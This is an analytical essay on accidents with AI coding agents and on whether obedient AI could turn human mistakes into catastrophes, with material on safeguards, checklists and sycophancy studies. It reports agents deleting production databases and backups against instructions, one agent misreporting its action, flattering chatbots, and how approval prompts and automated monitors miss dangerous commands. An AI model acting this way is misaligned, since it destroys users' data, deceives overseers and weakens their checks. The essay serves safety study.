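Serious damage is probably overrepresented in the reports, because they come from people who chose to complain in public, often on a page for reporting bugs. Users have little reason to report an accident they can repair in ten seconds.

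### Replit, Kiro and PocketOS

The Replit accident, the best known of these cases, is a poor example of a careless instruction because the user had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the production database anyway and then misreported what it had done. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

Replit had given the agent the credentials to delete live data, so its design was partly to blame. The agent's task also seemed to need a change to the database, which conflicted with the freeze. But the user had told the agent about the freeze. In the rebuilt version, two models running in their makers' own products asked for permission in all six sessions, so a different agent might have prevented the accident.

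In December 2025, Amazon engineers let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, make changes to a system used by cloud customers. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI error. It said that an engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a person typing the commands.

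Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an obvious reason to blame the permissions. Both accounts could be true, though. Kiro couldn't have deleted anything without those permissions, but they didn't make deletion the only way to do the job, and a human engineer might have chosen a less destructive one. The newspaper also reported that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, as they normally would. Wang and colleagues couldn't get any model to repeat the deletion in their cloud version of the incident. They attribute such failures to reports that describe the harmful command but little of what led up to it, so their attempt doesn't settle the argument.

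In April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on the company's system. The agent was reportedly working on the staging environment, a separate copy for testing changes. Ji and colleagues treat the instruction as underspecified because the user meant the work to stay in staging, but the instruction didn't enforce that limit.

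That seems generous to the agent, since a person asked to work on a test copy would hardly need to be told to leave the live database alone. It is fairer to the company, which gave an agent working on the test copy a way to reach production. Backups are supposed to protect against this kind of accident, but they didn't help because the agent could delete them too. In James Reason's Swiss cheese model, accidents like this happen when the holes in several layers of defence line up.

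People sometimes blame an AI agent for an accident it didn't cause. According to Wang and colleagues, one headline said an agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. It was one of two incidents in their collection that the sources contradicted. The correction may reach fewer people because human error is a less interesting story.

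### A careless order, too much access or bad judgement?

| Case | The order | The access | The agent's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Clear: no changes without permission | Could delete live data | Broke the rule and misreported the result |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Not public in any detail | Broader than expected, according to Amazon | Chose to delete and rebuild, according to the Financial Times |
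| PocketOS, April 2026 | A job on a test copy, with no limit enforced | Could reach the live database and its backups | Acted on the wrong system |
| Swedish television show | Unknown | Unknown | No fault established, since the broadcaster blamed a person |

Excessive access is the most common fault in the three deletions, and the one an organisation can find before anything goes wrong.

The larger collections also point to a mix of causes. Zhong and colleagues found that the model contributed to 168 of their 290 reports, the harness to 218 and the user to 105. These counts add up to 491, so the average report involved about 1.7 of the three. Singling out one of them as responsible is often unhelpful, as it is with the collapse of Barings, to which both Leeson and his managers contributed.

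Neither collection shows how often the instruction itself was at fault. Zhong and colleagues left out every report in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. The user errors they recorded all concern approving actions, for example by switching off permission prompts, rather than giving bad instructions. Wang and colleagues labelled each accident by the cause closest to the agent's decision, so they would record the deletion of the wrong database as a wrong target even if the request had been unclear. By their count, 23 of the 72 incidents with real harm involved a wrong target and 21 involved unchecked authority, meaning a drastic action without the limit or confirmation that a human process would require. Careless instructions could have contributed to incidents in both groups.

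Wang and colleagues investigated what caused the harm in 208 sessions by returning to the moment before the harmful step and letting the model choose again with one thing changed. In 63 sessions, removing the part of the task that asked for the step, or the pressure to take it, at least halved the harm. In 53, a warning at any point was enough, which suggests the agent had never noticed the hazard. In 42, even a warning just before the step didn't help, and nearly all of these came from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A session could count under more than one cause, and many had none that the researchers could identify. But the request mattered in about three sessions out of ten, and in many others the agent's judgement was plainly bad.

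Agents also misjudge fairly clear orders, so a user who writes careful instructions can still lose files. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), Do, Nguyen and colleagues gave coding agents simple jobs, such as deleting a named file or moving a function to another file. Two agents running GPT-5 deleted files they hadn't been asked to delete: smolagents in 24% of these file-management tasks and OpenHands in 16.5%. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may well do better.

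These accidents are weak evidence about a perfectly obedient AI, because in most of them the agent did something its user hadn't asked for or had forbidden. An obedient agent would have left the Replit database alone. If a user asks an agent to delete "the old one" without saying which one that is, it isn't clear what obeying would mean.

The case in these studies that comes closest to an agent causing harm by simply following instructions is an accident with Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work. The researchers' reconstruction uses files in iCloud, Apple's online storage, where a placeholder on the computer can stand in for a file kept online. The agent copies the placeholders instead of the files and then deletes the originals. The copies pass the user's own check. Two models did this in every session, both in their makers' own products and in the researchers' set-up. The files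 were lost because the agents carried out the plan they had been given. But a more careful agent could have noticed that the placeholders were empty, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 no longer made the mistake.

The collections may be missing many accidents like that one. If an agent deletes exactly what a careless person told it to, that person is the obvious one to blame and may prefer not to write about it.

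## Could an obedient AI turn an honest mistake into a catastrophe?

More obedience would have prevented many of the accidents with AI agents. A different argument concerns an AI that does exactly what its principal wants when the principal is wrong. It has four premises:

1. People still make ordinary errors when the stakes are very high.
2. AI enlarges what a single order can do.
3. The checks on orders don't grow at the same rate.
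4. Some effects can't be undone.

If all four hold for the same order, an honest mistake could cause a catastrophe. The bar for a catastrophe is high. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reserves "severe harm" for incidents that significantly harm humanity, and none of the accidents described so far comes close to that.

The premises must all hold at once. Citigroup's $81 trillion credit had enormous reach, but the bank could reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply the same standard to claims about extinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* Evidence that something could go wrong at the start doesn't show that the harm would spread, that nobody could stop it, or that people couldn't recover.

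### Errors, power and lasting effects

The first premise is probably true. Offering students in Nairobi a month's income for correct answers did little to improve their reasoning, and chief financial officers were most overconfident when markets were most volatile.

AI might even raise the error rate. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai worries that AIs on our side could give people so much power, so quickly, that people's moral development can't keep up. Their values might then give "essentially random answers" about what to do. Dai draws an analogy with machine-learning systems, which often fail in situations unlike those in their training data.

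Dai offers no data for this, and the history of the atomic bomb supports it only in part. Truman took control of the third bomb within days, after seeing what the first two had done. People can learn to handle new power if they get a second decision, but after a catastrophe they might not get one.

The Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold are more concerned about failings that people already have. They write that if machines don't behave much better than we do, we'll have "powerful new intelligence amplifying the dark sides of our own fallible natures". Their main example is tribalism, or how easily people ignore the suffering of strangers. Tribalism counts as an ordinary error because it is a bias common among well-meaning people, even though it isn't a slip or a miscalculation. They also mention King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and then couldn't eat.

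The second premise is well supported for everyday work, since one person can now set off days of labour in a morning. Whether AI will put catastrophic power within an ordinary person's reach is more speculative. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) argues that as people understand the world better, their technology lets individuals and small groups do more good and more harm. He asks whether someone will eventually discover a "recipe for ruin", a simple, inexpensive procedure that would let a person of typical education do catastrophic damage. None is known today. Nielsen expects that people will eventually find one and that AI will hasten the discovery, but he admits that this rests largely on intuitions more common among physicists than economists.

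Nielsen thinks how much power an AI confers matters more than who controls it. He writes that an "entirely obedient" system could do great damage on behalf of Vladimir Putin or Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that sought weapons to kill nearly everyone. Both examples involve people who mean harm, so they don't show that an honest mistake would be enough to cause a catastrophe. But he also worries about accidents, and mentions researchers who unintentionally made mousepox, a mouse virus, far deadlier.

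On the fourth premise, some effects are clearly permanent. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, reportedly expecting them to do little harm. They destroyed large areas of farmland. Rabbits multiply by themselves, so Austin needed no machines or borrowed money to cause this damage, and by the time the mistake was obvious nobody could undo it. Australia survived, however, and most irreversible effects are far from catastrophic, so the premise matters only for the few effects that are both irreversible and catastrophic.

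### When many people can each act alone

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives Austin's rabbits as an example of the unilateralist's curse. Many people could have brought rabbits to Australia, and only one of them had to misjudge the result for it to happen.

Suppose that each of N people can take some harmful action alone, and that each has a probability p of wrongly thinking it a good idea. A given person gets it right with probability 1 − p, so all of them get it right with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

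1 − (1 − p)^N

If each person has a 1% chance of making an error in a decision, the chance that at least one of them errs is about 10% for ten people, 63% for a hundred, and almost 100% for a thousand. To bring the risk for a hundred people down to 1%, each could err only once in 10,000 decisions.

Nobody in this model is selfish or reckless, and their estimates are unbiased. Some people overrate the action and others underrate it, but the most optimistic person decides whether it happens. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the action's harm equals one standard deviation of the errors in people's estimates. One person acting alone would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time, but with four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

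The curse makes the second premise more worrying. AI could increase both the number of people with a great deal of leverage and the amount each of them has. A president's sole authority over nuclear weapons is dangerous, but only one person in the United States holds it at any time.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity": people who could act alone should make themselves less likely to do so. They could share their evidence, hold a vote, or require a larger expected benefit before acting. In their model, the expected benefit each person should require is zero when only one person can act, half a standard deviation when two can, and one standard deviation when four can.

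They also raise an objection to their own principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their contemporaries, and Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had imagined how everyone with access to them would vote. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* develops this objection with further examples, such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. The essay argues that where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, people already understand the dangers, so well-meaning individuals acting alone add little risk.

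That is some comfort about known dangers, but less about unfamiliar ones. Austin, for example, wouldn't have thought of rabbits as a dangerous technology. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that acting alone may have done more good in the past because people were too deferential to authority, and that scientists are now much less deferential. A few famous successes and failures can't settle which effect is larger.

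The formula also assumes that people's errors are independent. If a hundred people ask the same AI for advice, they might all be right or all be wrong together. In that case, the chance that anyone acts is 1% instead of 63%. Shared errors are much safer than independent ones for something like releasing rabbits, where one action does nearly all the damage.

Shared errors are worse than independent ones if society can cope with one mistake but not with many at once. If a hundred people each have a 1% chance of erring, and they err independently, the chance that ten or more err at once is less than one in ten million. If they all share the same error, it is 1%. One person who directs a hundred agents shouldn't count as a hundred people in the formula, because the agents all start from that person's mistake.

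AI models share many errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites Kim and colleagues' comparison of more than 350 models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, chance alone would make them agree a third of the time, so their errors are far from independent.

### Do checks keep up?

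The third premise is the weakest because it predicts how much effort people will put into checking, and they could decide to put in more. The first and fourth describe things that already happen, and the second extends a clear trend.

Checks that grow more slowly than AI's power might still be good enough, just as a bridge built to carry ten times its usual traffic can cope if that traffic doubles. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them, and point out that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate.

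Some invented numbers illustrate how an obedient AI could turn an honest mistake into a catastrophe. Suppose people give AI systems a million orders a year that could be catastrophic if badly wrong. One order in a million is badly wrong, checks catch 99% of those, and half of the rest are irreversible. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.5% a year, or about 39% over a century. If the number of orders grows tenfold and the checks catch the same share of errors, the risk rises to about 5% a year. To keep it at 0.5%, the checks would have to miss only 0.1% of errors instead of 1%.

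Google DeepMind's researchers are more optimistic about mistakes, because mistakes involve no adversary and standard safety engineering has a good record. They think it has already made severe harm from human mistakes "extremely unlikely", partly because severe harm is such a high bar. Their reassurance isn't meant to cover every setting, since they also recommend keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, which would presumably include many military uses.

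Their judgement concerns mistakes made by the AI. In their example, an agent that runs a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes a power cut. This section covers cases where the person giving the order is the one missing the relevant information.

The historical reason applies here too, because it is about human mistakes. People have made countless errors and civilisation is still here, which is good evidence that it can survive them. But most of those errors had to pass through many other people before they could do much damage, so the record is less reassuring about a world in which errors don't have to.

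The lack of an adversary carries over less well to AI. Someone who makes an honest mistake doesn't want to cause harm, but may still work against a safeguard. The Citigroup trader in London dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click because the order looked right. A person who is sure that a safeguard is wrong could ask a capable, obedient AI to find a way around it, and the AI would try.

Safety engineering also takes time. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) notes that it took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled roughly a hundredfold. Airlines and regulators learned a great deal from crashes. Google DeepMind points out in its paper that with severe risks, nobody can wait to see the harm before deciding how to prevent it. Engineers can still learn from tests and small accidents, provided the small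 accidents resemble the large ones.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, thought that society usually copes with individual misjudgements. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), he imagined a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects. The researcher should pass it on, even if others would be more cautious, because later stages of testing exist to find side effects. Armstrong expected this kind of protection to fail when disasters are very rare, when regulation is weak, and when the technology is new. Leaded petrol did enormous harm partly because governments in the 1920s had no effective way to control pollution. He thought future AI would combine all three problems.

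### Three ways to obey

An AI that can carry out ten times as many orders can also check ten times as many for errors. If it found one, it could advise its principal, ask questions or refuse. Whether it would still be obedient depends on what obedience means.

Suppose a new variety of wheat is unusually vulnerable to rust, a fungal disease, but the trial summary lists it as resistant because somebody at the trial station swapped two labels. The head of a country's seed agency believes the summary and tells the AI that runs the agency's purchasing and deliveries to replace the old seed with the new variety before sowing.

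An AI that follows her instruction literally might replace all the old seed, including the reserve the agency keeps in case a harvest fails. That would add a second error to hers, because the agency would have no old seed to plant when the new wheat died.

An AI that obeys her intention understands that she meant the seed for this year's fields. It leaves the reserve alone, buys the new variety and delivers it to every farm within two weeks. The country loses most of its wheat even though the AI did exactly what she meant. The argument is about this case, where making the AI better at understanding instructions would only help it carry out the mistake more efficiently.

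An AI could also correct her false belief. Before ordering anything, it compares the summary with the station's records for each plot, finds that they disagree, and tells her. She rings the station and learns that the labels were swapped. The AI has delayed her order but served her goal of a good harvest.

But if the station had mislabelled the original plots too, the documents would all match, and only someone who had seen the plants would know something was wrong. Under the old system, hundreds of seed merchants would have handled the change over several seasons, and some would probably have tried the new wheat and seen it fail. By using the AI, the agency added one check but may have removed many others.

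She might also hear the warning and still tell the AI to go ahead. If it obeys, the harvest fails anyway, but refusing would take the decision away from the person responsible for it, who might have been right. Price and Vold worry that people would give up an important part of their autonomy to machines that keep them from behaving badly. They admit that losing a freedom can be progress, as when people lost the freedom to keep slaves, but they doubt that people want to live in a "well-curated moral zoo".

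Some mistakes can't be caught by checking a label. Suppose she asks whether a larger harvest now would justify exhausting the soil for the next generation. Dai thinks an AI sincerely trying to help with such questions could produce moral arguments that are "wrong but extremely persuasive". Correcting a false belief requires some way to tell that it is false, which may be hard to find when the belief is about values.

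### Does AI advice make people more accurate?

An AI can only correct people's errors if it is sometimes right when they are wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people with AI models on 3,957 questions about topics such as facts, bias and whether an agent's plan was safe. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. But they often got different questions wrong. The published percentages imply that Sonnet was right on about 41% of the questions the people got wrong, and wrong on about 20% of those they got right.

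Such an adviser would catch many errors but also argue against a fair number of correct decisions. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that AI models found hard, so the best models probably do better on ordinary questions. How much the adviser helps still depends largely on whether people can tell its good objections from its bad ones.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence on advice. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as investing money, estimating a tax bill or updating a probability. They first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before making some of the decisions, and made the others without one.

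The chatbot was sycophantic, meaning it tended to flatter people and agree with them. It raised considerations that supported what the person was already inclined to do 62% of the time. People still moved back towards the middle, although more than four fifths of the 249 experts the economists surveyed had expected the chatbot's sycophancy to push them further in the direction they already leaned. On questions with a correct answer, their errors shrank slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations, and they became 0.14 standard deviations more certain. These figures are on different scales, so they don't show whether the extra certainty was justified.

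Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot instructed to be more flattering, and 77% of its considerations supported the person's leaning. People who used it no longer moved towards the middle. It made people more certain and reduced errors by less than the ordinary chatbot did, although the difference in errors wasn't always statistically significant. People also found it less useful and less enjoyable, so companies may have little reason to make their chatbots flatter people even more.

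AI advice can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out the rule behind sets of three numbers, starting from 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people often guess something narrower, such as even numbers rising by two. Over three rounds, participants guessed the rule, said how likely they were to be right, and received another example from a chatbot.

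| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random examples of the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Gave examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Gave examples that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Had no instructions about which examples to give | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Without special instructions, the chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Even perfectly rational people would become overconfident if they didn't know how the chatbot chose its examples. Suppose that after seeing 2, 4, 6, everyone thinks the narrow rule is 60% likely and the true one 40%, and that 60% of them guess the narrow rule. An example like 8, 10, 12 is certain under the narrow rule, but suppose it has only a 10% chance under the true one. A rational person who sees it should then be 94% sure of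 the narrow rule (0.6 ÷ 0.64).

But the chatbot chose the example to fit the guess. Everyone who guessed the narrow rule gets an example like this and becomes 94% sure of that rule, which is false. Most people who guessed the true rule get a different kind of example and become certain of it. The average belief in the narrow rule is still exactly 60%, so people have become much more confident but, as a group, are no closer to the truth.

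This experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show that people would have done better alone. Conlon and Schwardmann included such a group, so their results are a better guide to whether ordinary advice helps on average. But the chatbot in the number game controlled all the new evidence, which makes the game a closer match for the seed agency's situation. If the agency's head asked for evidence that the new wheat resists rust, and the AI looked only for documents supporting that claim, she would keep her false belief and go ahead with more confidence.

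People may be especially easy to reassure about their own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 804 people imagined themselves in disputes where most outsiders thought they were in the wrong. Those who read a flattering reply from an AI were surer they were right than those whose AI agreed with the outsiders. The effect was about half as large in a second study, where people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. Both studies compared two kinds of AI, so they show the harm of flattery rather than of AI advice in general.

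Flattery could also weaken other checks by changing whom people ask. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks, most of whom discussed personal matters with an AI. The preference for asking friends and family instead of the AI was weaker among those who had a flattering AI than among those who had a neutral one. The difference was small, 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, and seemed to come more from feeling understood than from feeling certain.

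People can trust an adviser without following its advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed a donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups. A donation has no correct answer, so ignoring the advice wasn't an error, but the result suggests that a convincing warning may not change what someone does.

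Working with an AI can also make people's errors more like the AI's. When Shi and colleagues gave people three possible answers from Sonnet to choose from, their overall accuracy hardly changed. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong on its own, the share people got right fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. There was a similar drop with a second method, which used Google's Gemini. The researchers caution that their comparison doesn't prove the help caused the drop. If it did, working closely together makes a person and an AI less of an independent check on each other.

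The third premise is therefore doubtful but not refuted. Suppose an AI adviser caught 41% of the errors that got past every other check, the same share Sonnet would have caught of the people's wrong answers, and people always listened to it. In the invented example with a million dangerous orders a year, the risk would fall from 0.5% to about 0.3%. If the number of orders then grew tenfold, the risk would rise to about 3%. To bring the risk back to 0.5%, the adviser would have to catch 90% of those errors, including ones where the person giving the order was sure they were right.

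## Which safeguards keep errors small, and what do they cost?

An AI adviser that questions its principal's orders affects one part of the formula for expected harm, the share of errors that nobody stops in time. Other safeguards limit an error's reach, give people more time to notice it, or let them undo it. Nearly all of them require time or money.

Leverage makes those costs easier to justify. Suppose a check takes €5 of staff time, one order in 1,000 is wrong, and the check catches half of the wrong ones. It prevents one bad order for every 2,000 checked, so it pays for itself if a bad order costs more than €10,000 on average. Checking an order a thousand times larger takes about as long. A firm can therefore afford to check its few largest orders very thoroughly, even if checking every small one would be a waste.

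### Limits on reach

A limit on position size keeps losses small even if nobody notices the error. Société Générale applied the €125 million limit on Kerviel's desk to his falsified positions. Had it applied the limit to his real ones, a 13% loss would have cost about €16 million instead of €6.4 billion.

Capital rules help a firm survive an error but don't make the error smaller. Both kinds of limit cost money when the trader is right, because they shrink good bets as well as bad ones.

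Since July 2011, US brokers have had to enforce limits on orders before they reach the market. Until then, some let customers send orders straight to an exchange with no checks, which traders called "naked" access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like mistakes. The broker must manage these controls itself and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

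The SEC gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. An automatic block can stop the orders before anyone notices the fault.

Brokers don't always set up their blocks properly. Knight Capital's accident came a year after the rule took effect, and Knight's position limit couldn't stop an order. In its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA, which supervises US brokers, describes firms that set unreasonable limits, exempted certain types of order, or had no proper procedure for changing limits during the day. Traders can also override soft blocks. According to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*, the exchange alleged that until July 2025 the firm had no adequate system for reviewing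 such overrides.

None of this shows how many accidents the rule has prevented. That would require counting trading errors before and after 2011, and firms have little reason to publicise the ones they catch. The Citigroup accident in London, which the US rule didn't cover, is better evidence of how well the blocks work. Hard blocks removed more than half of the mistaken order, and soft blocks stopped none of it.

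For an AI agent, the equivalent of a position limit is a narrow set of permissions. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers who had turned off their agents' approval prompts because the interruptions slowed them down. The agents could also reach the company's production databases, and two of the agents deleted tables there during ordinary debugging. The company lost nothing because the tables were scratch copies that the developers meant to rebuild, but the agents could have deleted an important table just as easily.

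A security team that reviews alerts one at a time would find the two deletions harmless and close the case. The agents would keep the same access, and the next task might lead to a worse deletion. Salomon and colleagues propose recording the gap between an agent's task and its access as a fault in itself. The record would stay open until someone narrowed the access, added a missing control, or formally accepted the risk. For these agents, they recommend read-only access by default, temporary permission to make changes when a task needs it, and separate approval before an agent deletes or alters a production table.

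The three work for a security company, and a single anonymised case can't show how common the problem is. But their advice fits the PocketOS deletion, where an agent working on a test copy could reach live data. Narrow permissions slow people down because someone has to decide what each task requires, and an agent working overnight may have to stop and wait for access.

### The arithmetic of checking

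Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, the errors that slip past one reviewer are no harder than usual for the other, so together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. More generally,

share missed by both = share one reviewer misses × share of those that the other also misses

If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1%. But if the second reviewer misses half of the errors that got past the first, the pair miss 5%, so the second reviewer helps far less than their own 10% miss rate suggests. The gap grows proportionally as a firm adds reviewers. Three independent reviewers would miss 0.1%, but if each extra reviewer misses half of what is left, three miss 2.5%.

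Reviewers miss the same errors for several reasons. They may rely on the same information, as when the anaesthetist accepted the nurse's report about the drug pumps. Some errors, such as a few extra zeros among many, are hard for anyone to see. Both reviewers may be tired at the end of the same shift, or the junior one may not want to contradict the senior one.

People may also be less careful when they expect someone else to catch the error. If two reviewers each relax until they miss 32% of errors, together they miss about 10%, even if their misses are unrelated. That is no better than one careful person working alone, and it takes twice the staff. It is also harder to tell afterwards who was responsible.

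### Double-checks on medicines

Nurses double-check medicines often enough for researchers to measure whether it helps. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, by Westbrook and colleagues (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The hospital required a second nurse to check 3,563 of these doses, and one almost always did. Only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent, while 92.5% were "primed", meaning one nurse shared information that could influence the other.

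The required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the data are consistent with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. The range is wide partly because nurses skipped or only partly completed the check for just 231 doses, which left a small comparison group. The result is a reason to doubt primed checks, but it provides almost no evidence about independent ones.

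Nurses also chose to double-check about a quarter of the doses for which the hospital didn't require it. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these doses. Perhaps the checks helped because the nurses wanted a second opinion, but they may also have asked for one when the ward was quiet and errors were less likely anyway.

Each double-check took 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 without. If this checking time and these error rates applied to the same hospital, its staff would spend about 124 hours double-checking to prevent one error. This estimate is very rough because the studies may not define errors in the same way. But it suggests double-checking could be worthwhile for a drug that can kill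 at the wrong dose and wasteful for a vitamin tablet.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies. Only three were of good quality, and only one of those found significantly fewer errors with double-checking. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should keep using independent checks, but judiciously. That advice seems fair, because few studies have tested truly independent checks.

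Getting people to check independently is also hard on a busy ward. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* that nurses skip checks because they are interrupted, have heavy workloads, can't find a free colleague, or think the risk is low. The researchers recommend requiring checks mainly in higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to do them properly.

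### Surgical checklists

Checklists have stronger, though still disputed, evidence. In *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item World Health Organization (WHO) checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications from 11% to 7%. The study had no comparison hospitals, so other changes could explain some of the improvement.

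Ontario then required hospitals to publish how often they used surgical checklists, which in effect tested checklists across a whole province. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 procedures before the change with 106,000 after it, at 101 hospitals. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The data are consistent with a reduction of up to a fifth in the odds of death, but not with one close to the halving in the WHO study.

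Ontario's hospitals used the checklist in at least 98% of operations, but that figure is self-reported. Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. Deaths there fell only among patients whose checklists were complete, although staff may have been more likely to skip items when a patient was already in serious trouble. Ontario didn't require team training. In the WHO study, staff may have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were watching.

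A randomised trial in Norway supports checklists. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues introduced the list to five surgical specialties at two hospitals in random order. Staff went through it before anaesthesia, before the operation began, and before the head surgeon left. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% where staff used all three parts. The fall was 7.5 percentage points when operations where staff skipped some or all of the list were included. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this could have been chance. With only five specialties, random order can't balance all the differences between earlier and later patients. The later patients included many more orthopaedic cases, which the researchers had to adjust for.

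Later results also favour checklists but are not conclusive. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that surgical deaths fell by 36.6% in relative terms after Scotland introduced checklists nationally, with no similar improvement among non-surgical patients. But the checklist was one part of a larger safety programme. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) reviewed 300 studies and found clearer benefits for teamwork than for patients. Only 38% of the studies described how staff had gone through the checklist.

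The most plausible reading is that checklists help when a team uses them seriously, and that ordering teams to use them mainly ensures that people tick the boxes. A government that gave such an order would probably get a result closest to Ontario's.

### What aviation does differently

Hospitals borrowed the checklist from aviation, an industry that has made a dangerous activity very safe. Airlines plan for mistakes by putting two pilots in the cockpit, rehearsing emergencies in simulators, and having engineers inspect one another's most critical work. Investigators publish the causes of crashes so that other airlines can avoid them.

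Independent checks still need a rule for what to do when they disagree. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. An air traffic controller had told one crew to descend, while their collision-avoidance system signaled them to climb. The crew obeyed the controller and descended into the other aircraft, whose pilots were descending on instructions from their own system. Following both systems would have kept the aircraft apart, but the crew had conflicting guidance about whether to obey the system or the controller. International rules now clearly require pilots to follow the system.

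Aircraft and engines have improved too, so checks and training can't account for the whole safety record. Aviation also has an advantage in scale that is hard to copy. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so even rare faults turn up often enough to study, and most of them kill no one.

### When approval becomes routine

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each command or file change by default. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which warns of "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figure as 97%.

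Most commands are harmless, so people can have a high approval rate and still be reading each prompt. To test whether people were reading, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

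Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated check, a separate AI model that decides whether to block each action. The results can be arranged to show how far the two checks overlapped:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The automated check missed 116 commands. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the automated check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of these, but they caught six. Using both checks together would therefore have reduced the share missed only from 11.0% to 10.4%. The testers added little mainly because they caught few commands overall, but the overlap between their misses and the automated check's reduced their contribution further.

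Anthropic sells the product and ran the comparison. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose own database was at risk. But real users avoid the prompts too, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. When Claude presents a whole plan, however, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections surely concern quality rather than danger, but people seem to think harder about one plan than about the fiftieth command.

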